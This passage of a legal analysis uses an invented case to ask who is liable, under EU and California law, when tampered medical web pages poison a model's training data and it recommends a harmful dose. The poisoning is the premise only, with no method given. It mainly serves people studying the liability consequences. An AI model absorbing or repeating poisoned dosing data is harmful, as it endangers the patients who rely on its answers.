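In the invented case from earlier, a tamperer altered 250 medical pages, a developer's model learned a false dose from them, and a patient's kidneys failed. Suppose the developer first sold the tool in January 2027 to hospitals in an EU country that had put the new directive into law, and the patient's losses come to the equivalent of $2 million.

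The patient's strongest claim is against the developer. The chatbot is software, so it is a product, and people are entitled to expect that a tool sold to advise doctors won't recommend twice the safe dose.

The developer could argue that the wrong dose is information rather than a defect in the product. In *Krone* (2021), a reader followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. That ruling would help the owners of the 250 altered pages, but it should help the developer less, because the new directive expressly covers AI systems and this system's purpose is to give correct doses.

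The defence about undiscoverable defects is also likely to fail, because it applies only if nobody could have discovered that the product was unsafe. A pharmacist could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot for the dose, even if the developer had no practical way to find all 250 pages.

The developer would owe the patient the full amount. Neither the tamperer's crime nor the doctor's failure to check the dose reduces its liability, because both people are third parties. The developer's contract with the hospital can't change that, though it may affect how the two divide the cost afterwards. If the hospital's insurer has already paid the patient, the insurer can usually claim against the developer in the patient's place.

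The hospital could also be liable under national medical negligence law if the doctor should have checked a rarely used drug in a standard reference. The nonprofit that maintains the corpus would almost certainly not be liable. Neither would the website owners, unless their security was unusually bad and a national court took a very broad view of their duties.

The AI Act adds little for this patient. A dosing tool is probably a medical device, so Article 15 won't apply to it until August 2028. The EU's medical device rules already require software makers to follow the state of the art in information security, and a court could presume a defect if a maker breaks them.

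If a nonprofit had instead released the model for free outside any commercial activity, and the hospital had installed it without help from a company, the directive wouldn't apply to the nonprofit. The patient would have to rely on a negligence claim, most likely against the hospital.

### The hospital case in California

In California, the patient would probably sue both the hospital and the developer. The claim against the hospital would be for ordinary malpractice. For injuries short of death, state law limits what a hospital must pay for pain and suffering to $470,000 in 2026, but the limit doesn't apply to a software company.

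Against the developer, the patient could try strict product liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit point in different directions:

- In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.
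- In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), an aircraft crashed while its crew was using a landing chart. The court treated the chart as a product and held its publisher liable, although the error came from the government's data.

A dosing tool looks more like a landing chart than an encyclopedia, since people use it to get one exact answer and act on it. The second case would also help the patient, because the publisher couldn't avoid liability by blaming its source. But California's courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product, so the patient would also claim negligence.

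To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, American judges sometimes compare its cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). On the invented figures used earlier, a search of the corpus costs $40,000, the chance of tampering is 1%, and the search works half the time. The expected saving for one injured patient is:

0.01 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

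On that basis, skipping the search wouldn't be negligent. The result changes if the false dose would injure more than four patients before anyone noticed, which is plausible for a model that several hospitals use.

The patient has a better argument, which is that the developer told the hospital it screened medical pages. Under American law, a company that takes on a task for other people's protection must usually do it with reasonable care, and can be liable to a third person who is injured because someone relied on the company to do it. A developer that never ran the screening would have a weak defense, but one that ran it carefully and still missed the pages might win. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still blame other people.

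The maintainer is unlikely to have to pay damages. It promised nothing and, like the publisher of the mushroom book, probably had no duty to check what others had written. Section 230, a federal law, also stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of someone else's content, which may protect the maintainer and any platform that hosts the corpus.

California differs most from the EU in how it treats the tamperer's share. Negligent defendants there are each liable for all of the patient's medical costs and lost income, but for pain and suffering only in proportion to their own fault. Juries can assign a percentage of the fault to someone who isn't in court. Suppose the $2 million consists of $1.2 million in medical costs and lost income and $800,000 for pain and suffering. The jury puts 40% of the fault on the unknown tamperer, 35% on the developer and 25% on the hospital.

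| Who bears it | Medical costs and lost income | Pain and suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $700,000 | $280,000 | $980,000 |
| Hospital | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Patient, unless someone finds the tamperer | $0 | $320,000 | $320,000 |

The developer and the hospital divide the $1.2 million in proportion to their fault, so they also pay the tamperer's share of it. The patient receives nothing for the tamperer's share of the pain and suffering. Under the EU directive, the developer would owe the patient the whole $2 million if national law compensates pain and suffering to the same extent.

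The developer is unlikely to recover the $5 million it spends on retraining under either system. The EU directive compensates only individuals, and American negligence law seldom covers a purely financial loss like this one. Because the corpus licence disclaims any promise about quality, the developer could recover the money only from the tamperer or from its own insurer.
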